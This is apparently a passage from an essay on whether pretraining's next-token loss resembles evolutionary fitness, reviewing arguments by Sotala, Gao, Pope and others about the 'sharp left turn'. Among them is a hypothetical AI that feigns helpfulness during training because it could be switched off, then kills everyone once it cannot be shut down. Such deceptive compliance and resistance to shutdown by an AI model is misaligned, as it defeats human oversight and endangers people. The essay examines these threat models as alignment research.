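In evolution, the logarithm depends on the whole population having the same luck. Bergstrom and Lachmann contrast drought, which affects every plant at once, with predators, which kill only some members of a herd. If each seed had an independent chance of landing somewhere wet, good and bad luck would average out within a generation, and a large lineage would do best by producing only the wet-year type. In pretraining, the logarithm is part of the loss by definition, whatever the text is like.

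Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, go much further and propose that fitness simply is a kind of prediction. In each generation, selection multiplies a type's share of the population by its fitness and divides by the average fitness. Bayes' theorem revises the probability of a hypothesis in the same way, multiplying it by how likely the hypothesis made the evidence and dividing by the average likelihood. They therefore treat each type as a hypothesis about the environment and define its fitness in environment $e$ as

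$$w_s(e) = \alpha(e)\, p(e \mid s)$$

where $p(e \mid s)$ is the probability that type $s$ in effect gives to that environment, and $\alpha(e)$ is a scale that all types share. The type with the most accurate forecast grows fastest in the long run. Bettencourt and colleagues conclude that natural selection maximises information about the environment. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) makes a narrower proposal, that information and fitness are equivalent measures once fitness is counted relative to a population whose types are unrelated to its environment.

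Any set of forecasts can be turned into fitnesses, but not every set of fitnesses can be turned into forecasts. Fitness and next-token loss are therefore not two versions of one objective, as they would be if Bettencourt and colleagues were right in general. A type's probabilities have to add up to one, but its fitnesses don't have to satisfy a matching rule. In Levins's example, the two specialists can be read as forecasters only if $\alpha$ is 1.2 for both habitats. The generalist would then give each habitat a probability of 58%, or 117% in total. A mutation that saved energy in every environment would cause the same problem, since no forecaster can give a higher probability than another to every possible outcome.

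Language models obey the rule because, after a given context, a model can raise the probability of one token only by lowering the probability of others. An organism, however, can sometimes improve at everything. Bettencourt and colleagues also restrict the exact result to asexual organisms under selection alone, and treat mutation, genetic recombination and chance fluctuations as complications.

### Nobody sets the habitat frequencies

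Developers choose mixture weights, usually with a set of tests in mind. The climate determines how often wet years occur, and nobody adjusts that frequency to produce better plants. Natural selection therefore has no counterpart to the criterion developers use to compare mixtures. Breeders are the closest match to developers, since they can decide both which animals reproduce and where they live.

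Organisms can nevertheless change the weights themselves. An insect that lays its eggs on one kind of plant decides which habitat its offspring will face. In Levins's example, the generalist had the advantage when the habitats were equally common because specialists spent half their time in the wrong one. A specialist that always finds its own habitat scores 1.0 instead of 0.6. When Ravigné and colleagues let habitat preference evolve along with success in each habitat, their models always ended with specialists unless genetic constraints prevented it, even in cases where generalists would have won without habitat choice. A language model in pretraining cannot add more of the text it predicts well to its training data.

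The habitat can also change. The biologist Richard Lewontin objected to the view that the environment exists beforehand and organisms must respond to it, which *Adaptationism* calls "externalist". One of Sotala's examples, from a textbook, is a fruit bush that evolves a trunk. While trunks are rare, the few trees take light from the bushes around them. Once every plant has a trunk, the trees shade one another, use much of their energy to grow wood and produce less fruit than the bushes did. At each step selection favoured the plants that left more offspring than their neighbours, but the average plant ended up leaving fewer.

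Sotala also describes bacteria that make a toxin together with its antidote. They kill their competitors and spread. When only immune bacteria remain, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote do better. Once the toxin is gone, the antidote is also a waste and the population loses it, which gives bacteria that make both the advantage again. Each round of selection changes which bacteria are favoured next, so the cycle continues without an outside event like the soot.

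Rueffler and colleagues explain why evolution rarely maximises a fixed quantity in such cases. When types affect one another, the fitness of each possible type changes whenever a new type takes over. The useful measure is then invasion fitness, the growth rate of a rare newcomer among the current residents. Selection can even lead a population to a trait value where newcomers on either side do better than the residents, and the population may then split in two. The loss on a fixed training corpus doesn't shift in this way, because the probability that a model gives to a passage doesn't depend on which other models exist.

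### Is fitness a single property?

Philosophers of biology disagree about what fitness is, and some deny that it is a property of organisms. There is no such disagreement about the next-token loss, because anyone with the model and the text can compute it.

The simplest definition of fitness, the number of offspring an organism leaves, makes "the fittest leave the most offspring" true by definition. It also gives odd results when luck is involved. In an example from Bettencourt and colleagues, a well-camouflaged butterfly that happens to be eaten by a bird before breeding has a fitness of zero, and a conspicuous one that survives by chance counts as fitter. One response is the propensity interpretation, which defines fitness as an organism's disposition to survive and reproduce in a given environment. On this view, the camouflaged butterfly was fit even though it died, just as a glass is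 fragile even if nobody drops it.

Such a disposition still needs a measure. For the desert plants, expected growth in a single year and growth over many years were both reasonable measures, but they ranked the strategies differently. *The two faces of fitness*, by the philosopher Elliott Sober, distinguishes between using fitness to describe how well an organism suits its surroundings and using it to predict how the numbers of different types will change. An older paper, *fitness as a function*, similarly separates fitness from adaptedness. It treats fitness as a rate of increase that depends on population size, the environment, and traits such as birth and death rates.

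The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested another definition, in which one organism is fitter than another if its traits better solve the "design problems" set by the environment. The entry on fitness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what these problems are, how many there are and how anyone could measure success at them. If solving them just means leaving more descendants, the definition again measures fitness by descendants. If not, then keeping warm, finding food and avoiding predators are separate problems, and the definition needs a way to weight them. Asking how many problems there are is much like asking how many domains a corpus has. The number of descendants gives the problems a common scale, as the loss does for the domains.

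Mohan Matthen and André Ariew took a more radical position in 2002. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry summarises it as the view that fitness merely expresses the probable rates at which populations reproduce. On this view, the theory of natural selection describes how groups grow and shrink at different rates, but not how well any organism is adapted to its surroundings.

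Much of the disagreement between Sotala and Gao depends on which of these views is right. If fitness is a disposition of each moth, it can help cause dark wings to spread, as Gao's reply requires. If Matthen and Ariew are right, fitness only summarises the spread, and the causes are the soot, the birds and the colour of the wings. This is close to what Sotala says about the breeder's 45 and 32.5.

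## Which kind of single objective does the evolution argument need, and does pretraining have it?

A weak form of the evolution argument is that good behaviour in training doesn't show how a system will behave in new conditions. This doesn't require a single objective in any of the four senses, and it is true of pretraining however many sources the text comes from. A stronger form is the prediction, based on human history, that an AI will stray very far from its objective. This requires a statement of the objective that is both complete and short enough to serve as a goal, and neither pretraining nor natural selection seems to have one.

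### A weak argument and a strong one

Sotala's moth example comes from a 2023 post, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. Its alternative title, *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, states the conclusion. Sotala argues that selection gave humans many desires, including separate desires for sex, children and protecting children, and that people still have all of them. If so, the human case is weak evidence that an AI trained to care about human values would keep caring about them as it became more capable.

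In the discussion below the post, Sotala separated two arguments from evolution. The weak argument is that the purpose that led a process to create a behaviour does not constrain the behaviour afterwards. An AI may pursue the intended goal in training, but there is no particular reason to expect it to continue once conditions change enough. Sotala agrees with this. The strong argument adds that an AI will probably depart from its training goal until the goal is unrecognisable, because selection optimised humans for fitness and humans now do things that have nothing to do with it. Sotala reads Soares and MIRI's *AGI Ruin* as making the strong argument.

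Sotala thinks only the strong argument needs selection to have favoured one coherent thing throughout. If selection favoured many things, or different things at different times, then people who want art and friendship as well as children are still doing what selection shaped them to do.

Gao replied that the weak argument is enough, and that it matters whether the system has abstract drives, not whether training has a sole or constant goal. A drive to blink fixes the behaviour, but curiosity and the fear of death leave open how to satisfy them, so a mind has to work that out from what it knows. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then people with the same drives as their ancestors learned how diseases work, set up international bodies and wiped out smallpox.

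Sotala doesn't count this as a sharp left turn, because people in the distant past would have understood it. They might have cheered a story about magicians who destroyed a plague forever, and modern readers can still follow the motives in *Gilgamesh*. Sotala thinks we would generally be happy with the result if an AI carried its drives into new conditions in this way.

That holds only if the AI's drives were good from the start, so constant drives are reassuring only to someone who already knows what they are. Gao describes an AI that wants to make tiny metallic squiggles. During training it makes people happy, because unhappy people could turn it off. Once nobody can turn it off, it kills everyone and makes squiggles. Its drive stayed constant throughout, and its motives are no harder to follow than Gilgamesh's.

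The commenter who proposed the rule about long fur and cold explained why training may not reveal them. Selection favours everything that coincides with the intended criterion under current conditions. Evolution could not select for wanting fitness instead of wanting food and sex, because both led to the same behaviour in the ancestral environment. Which one emerged depended on which was simpler for a brain to implement.

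The next-token loss has the same blind spot. Let $f(c)$ be the share of training positions at which the context is $c$, and $p(x \mid c)$ the frequency with which token $x$ then follows. Grouping the loss by context gives

$$L(q) = -\sum_c f(c) \sum_x p(x \mid c) \ln q(x \mid c)$$

If a context never occurs in training, $f(c)$ is zero and the model's predictions there don't affect the sum. Very rare contexts barely affect it. If a model's loss is 5 nats higher than it should be in one context per billion, its average loss rises by only 0.000000005 nats. What real networks do in unfamiliar contexts depends on how they generalise, though it isn't arbitrary. All of this is true whether the text comes from one source or a million.

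Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) accepts that a process can select by one criterion and produce a creature with other goals, but it says evolution supports no stronger claim. A commenter there made the same point without relying on evolution, saying that a low loss doesn't show how a system achieves it, so nobody can safely infer what the system will do outside its training conditions.

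### How far have humans strayed?

The strong argument depends on a large gap between human behaviour and fitness, but critics dispute how large it is. Sotala points out that people limited their families long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one set of fieldwork ended in infanticide. In a 2022 survey, only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any. Gao answers that the old drives now produce fewer and fewer children, whatever people say they want.

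*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and humans have done extremely well by that measure. A commenter under *The Evolution Argument Sucks* gives what seems the fairest summary, that humans do far better than chance at producing babies but far worse than they could. The critics compare humans with chance or with their ancestors, while Yudkowsky and Soares, in their sperm bank example, compare them with the maximum possible. The human case supports a prediction of extreme divergence only when humans are compared with that maximum.

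### Scale and constancy

Neither form of the evolution argument needs a common scale. A dog breeder could require every parent to pass both a herding test and a temperament test, without deciding how much herding ability would make up for a worse temperament, and the puppies might still behave badly in a city flat. Pretraining does have a common scale, the next-token loss. The criterion for choosing the data mixture is a second scale, and the two can rank models differently.

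Reinforcement learning usually assumes that any goal can be expressed as maximising one number, an idea called the reward hypothesis. Sensorimotor AI's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light* (2026) describes a challenge to this from Mani Hamidi of the University of Tübingen, who draws on accounts of biological motivation with several objectives that don't reduce to one number. But these accounts describe what organisms want, and selection could still operate on a single measure, the number of descendants, while producing organisms whose wants have no common unit.

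*Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* argues that what evolution has produced overall depends on how much each organism counts, since it made bacteria and trees as well as humans. The training loss depends on the mixture weights in a similar way. Participants in the discussion asked why this mattered. It matters little for the evolution argument, because step 1 is about the ancestors of humans, not life in general.

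Sotala and Gao disagree more sharply about whether evolution's objective stays constant. Sotala says evolution keeps changing what it favours, whereas developers training an AI to classify pictures keep the criterion fixed. Gao instead compares evolution to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A tactic that beats weak opponents early in training stops working once every version of the program has learned the defence, so the moves that earn a reward change even though winning is always rewarded. Sotala objects that the bacteria with the toxin are more like a program rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again.

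Pretraining is more constant than that. Changing the data mixture for Soofi S made errors on German text count for more, but the loss never penalised good predictions of German. The weak argument works without this much constancy, but the strong one arguably requires it, because if evolution's target kept reversing, that alone would explain why humans don't aim at any one thing.

### Complete or short, but not both

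Nobody can show that humans strayed from what selection favoured without first stating what it favoured. That statement must also be short enough for a mind to hold if the claim is that humans failed to adopt it as an aim. The strong argument therefore needs a single goal that completely describes what selection favoured.

Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a dialogue between the optimist Simplicia and the pessimist Doomimir, illustrates the difficulty. Simplicia uses the example of a dairy farmer, who breeds cows for milk and not for fitness, to make much the same point as Sotala's moth breeder. By the same standard, nature bred humans to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease, and humans still care about most of these things. Describing the target with this longer list, instead of as fitness, makes the mismatch between the target and what humans care about look much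 smaller.

"Leave many descendants" is short, but it leaves out the circumstances that determined which moths did, such as soot and birds. A rule that covered every circumstance would be too long for any animal to follow as a goal. Similarly, "give the next token a high probability" fits in a sentence, but it leaves out the data mixture, so two developers can follow it and produce models with different knowledge. A list of every training document would complete the description, but it would be trillions of tokens long.

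Yudkowsky could reply that his argument never depended on fitness being simple. In *AGI Ruin*, the simplicity of fitness makes the failure more striking, because if selection couldn't instil even a very simple target, a complicated one should be harder still. On this reading, the argument loses some of its force if fitness is complicated, but the weak argument remains.

The short version also describes two kinds of model. One only predicts text. The other has accurate prediction as a goal and, given any influence over the world, would fill it with text that is easy to predict. Pretraining can't distinguish them, because the model's guesses never affect what comes next. Simplicia thinks the plain predictor is much more likely, because networks favour simple functions and this is the simplest one that fits web text. That is a reasonable guess about how networks generalise, but the loss doesn't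 rule out the other model.

Nobody wants a finished assistant to care about next-token loss, so it doesn't matter to developers if a model fails to adopt its pretraining objective as a goal. Since "predict the next token" never described what developers want from the model, the mismatch that matters to them is between the model's goals and their own.

### Billions of corrections

Simplicia's main reply to the evolution argument is that training can provide far more guidance than natural selection does. Natural selection only determines which gene variants spread, not what the animal should do, so the drives that emerged depended on accidents of the ancestral environment. Developers can supply as much guidance as they like, and more guidance leaves fewer solutions that fit. Simplicia concludes that with language models "we trained for X and got X", where X is predicting web text.

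A person's reproductive success comes to a few numbers over a lifetime, while the main stage of Olmo 3's training scored about 5.9 trillion predictions. In Simplicia's terms, choosing a data mixture amounts to designing the ancestral environment in detail.

Doomimir accepts that training data can shape behaviour. The shortest program that does a certain kind of arithmetic correctly for all numbers up to a googol (a one followed by a hundred zeros) would probably also be right for larger numbers. But that is a claim about one task, one way of searching for programs and one kind of new input. It doesn't follow that a search will produce a mind with the goals the people who assembled the data hoped for.

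A large number of corrections can also cover few kinds of situation. A trillion corrected predictions about recipes put few constraints on what an assistant does when it finds a stranger's password. Developers can fill some of these gaps by adding text to the mixture, and the aligned documents in *Alignment Pretraining* improved models' choices even in situations the documents didn't cover. But developers have to either think of each gap and fill it, or rely on the model to generalise well from the text they did include.

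### Training as breeding

A January 2026 LessWrong post suggests that selective breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. Breeders choose their animals' living conditions and which behaviour to favour, much as developers choose the training text and the rewards. It makes more sense to judge dogs by whether they are good with people than by whether they maximise their fitness. Most dogs are good with people because people bred them to be.

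The post's case for optimism rests less on dogs than on what gradient descent can do and breeding can't. Gradient descent doesn't depend on chance mutations, and it can produce a model that understands what its developers want, whereas no dog's genes contain the concept of an ideal companion. The post doesn't treat dogs as proof that the method is safe, since dogs with superhuman intelligence might replace humanity with owners who gave them more attention and play. It also concedes that understanding a goal is different from having it.

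A developer choosing a data mixture is perhaps more like a farmer who tries a different feed on each new herd than like a breeder. During a run, the mixture determines which situations the model meets, as an animal's surroundings do. Between runs, developers compare models and keep the better recipe, which resembles choosing which animals to breed. But offspring inherit their parents' genes, whereas DoReMi and Olmix discard the small models and start the large one from random weights, so only the mixture proportions carry over.

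### Research as evolution, training as a lifetime

Another proposal, from a commenter under Noosphere89's *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"* (2024), compares evolution to the whole field of machine-learning research, and an organism's lifetime of learning to a training run. Genes build a brain with a system of rewards, and the brain learns from experience what the genes don't specify. Similarly, researchers design a network and a loss, and gradient descent trains the network.

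This mapping has two gaps where the original argument had one. Human values differ both from what would earn the brain the most reward and from what would maximise fitness. The commenter expects an AI model's values to differ in the same way from whatever scores best in training and from its creators' intentions. One reply was that the second gap should be far smaller than evolution's, because developers can specify what they want in much more detail.

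The search for a mixture fits this mapping better than it fits breeding. Developers train a fresh model on each version of a recipe, score the models and keep only the recipe, much as a genome outlasts the animals that carry it. Fitness corresponds to the score used to choose the mixture, such as Olmix's average error on its tests. The next-token loss corresponds to something like hunger, which guides learning within one lifetime. On this mapping, pretraining has the mismatch that the evolution argument describes, because nothing in pretraining gives the model the goal of scoring well on the tests. However, step 5 of the argument matches fitness to the loss function instead.

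Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) uses a similar mapping to reject the comparison altogether. Evolution adjusts the genome about once a generation, while a brain that updates twice a second for 20 years makes around 1.2 billion updates. Before humans had culture, almost everything a brain learned was lost at death. Once culture began to preserve a little of it, human abilities grew very fast. Pope argues that AI has no comparable store of wasted learning to draw on.

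Developers throw away the small models they train in a mixture search, but this wastes little learning. Measured by parameters times tokens, the 832 small runs in Olmix's largest search would together amount to about 0.2% of the compute needed to train a seven-billion-parameter model on 5.9 trillion tokens.

Pope also denies that modern humans are ancestral humans in new surroundings. Modern humans have learned from birth in modern conditions, so the two groups are more like separate training runs of one design on different data. If that is right, contraception is an example of what can happen when the training mixture changes. It provides much less evidence about how a finished model behaves in new situations, which is what step 4 of the evolution argument needs.

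*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the genome with a network's architecture and training settings. Evolution couldn't make every adult want fitness by specifying only the genome, but no developer is trying to control an AI's goals through architecture and training settings alone. The data mixture is a large part of the difference, because a training recipe lists everything the network will be trained on, while a genome can't list everything its carrier will see and hear.

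*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* says it is plausible that developers will try many settings and keep whichever works best, as mixture searches do. It argues that this doesn't support the evolutionary comparison, because a human still designs most of the inner algorithm and can read it. People do design gradient descent and can read it, but this is much less true of the network it produces, which nobody can yet read in full.

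Pope illustrates the case against learning from evolution with an imaginary carmaker whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing from the explosions. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* replies that if the leading carmaker did this, it would be useful evidence about whether to trust companies to avoid obvious dangers. But this is a reason to worry about AI developers, and it doesn't support inferring an AI's goals from human desires.

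### Do developers know what they are rewarding?

The next-token formula leaves most of the training target open, which is reason for both hope and worry. Developers can fill in the rest as they wish by choosing the data mixture. But they choose it largely by looking at test scores, and a mixture can raise a test score for reasons that nobody intended or noticed.

The hopeful lesson has good support for abilities. In the LinMix experiments, choosing the data mixture to suit a programming test greatly improved the score on it. There is less evidence about goals and values, and it is less consistent. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI systems ended up slightly better than the baseline after later training. The developers controlled the text exactly, but they could not have predicted this effect from the mixture alone.

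How precise the control has to be also matters. Doomimir supposes that a good future requires getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right, which means picking out one possibility in about $10^{30}$, and expects training on human-like behaviour to supply only a few of those bits. Simplicia suspects that less precision is needed, and that a rough approximation of human values would preserve much of what people care about. Neither offers a way to measure how many bits are needed, and a different number could reverse the conclusion.

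Doomimir supports the worrying lesson with examples from breeding. Selecting insects for small population size led them to eat larvae instead of breeding less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. Simplicia replies that breeders who had thought carefully about what they were selecting for could have expected both results.

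The hen example is a poor guide to mixture searches, because candidate models don't interact and so can't raise their scores by harming one another. The insect example is a better guide, since a score can often improve in more than one way. Something like this happened with the FineWeb-Edu filter. Its developers selected for educational value, but most of the benefit came from changing the mixture of topics and formats.

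Side effects on behaviour can be just as hard to see. In *Alignment Pretraining*, removing text about AI from ordinary web pages made the model choose misaligned actions less often, so a standard corpus had been influencing those choices without anyone intending it. A developer who tested only mathematics and coding would have missed this influence. None of these experiments tested whether benchmark-driven mixtures give models hidden goals. They do show that developers can change a model a great deal through its training text, and that they have to test the model to find out how.

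### When training rewards actions

Doomimir responds to the claim that developers trained for prediction and got a predictor by pointing out that they then immediately subjected it to reinforcement learning. Many people who use the evolution argument are thinking mainly of this later stage. AlphaGo learned by reinforcement, and Gao's squiggle-maker is the same kind of AI.

The two stages have more in common mathematically than this suggests. In REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning, each update to the parameters is

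$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the model gave action $a$ in situation $s$, $G$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. A commenter on Sotala's post points out that the reward only multiplies the update. On this view, reward measures how strongly training reinforces an action, just as fitness in Sotala's account measures how strongly selection favours a trait. Pretraining uses the same formula, with the actual next token as the action and $G$ equal to 1. Doubling a domain's mixture weight doubles its average contribution to the updates, so mixture weights act much like rewards.

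In pretraining, the actions come from text that the developers chose, whereas in reinforcement learning they come from the model itself, so an action that happens to earn a reward becomes more frequent and then earns more rewards. The commenter thinks that the result is still fairly predictable from the actions that training reinforced. In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the upper right. Its behavior was consistent in the commenter's sense, because it did what it had always done, but it failed to find the cheese.

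Simplicia is relaxed about reinforcement learning partly because the dialogue assumes that developers use only a little of it, often with a penalty on outputs to which the pretrained model would have given very low probability. Developers have since made the reinforcement learning stage much longer. The more of a model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, the less it matters for the evolution argument whether pretraining had one objective or many.
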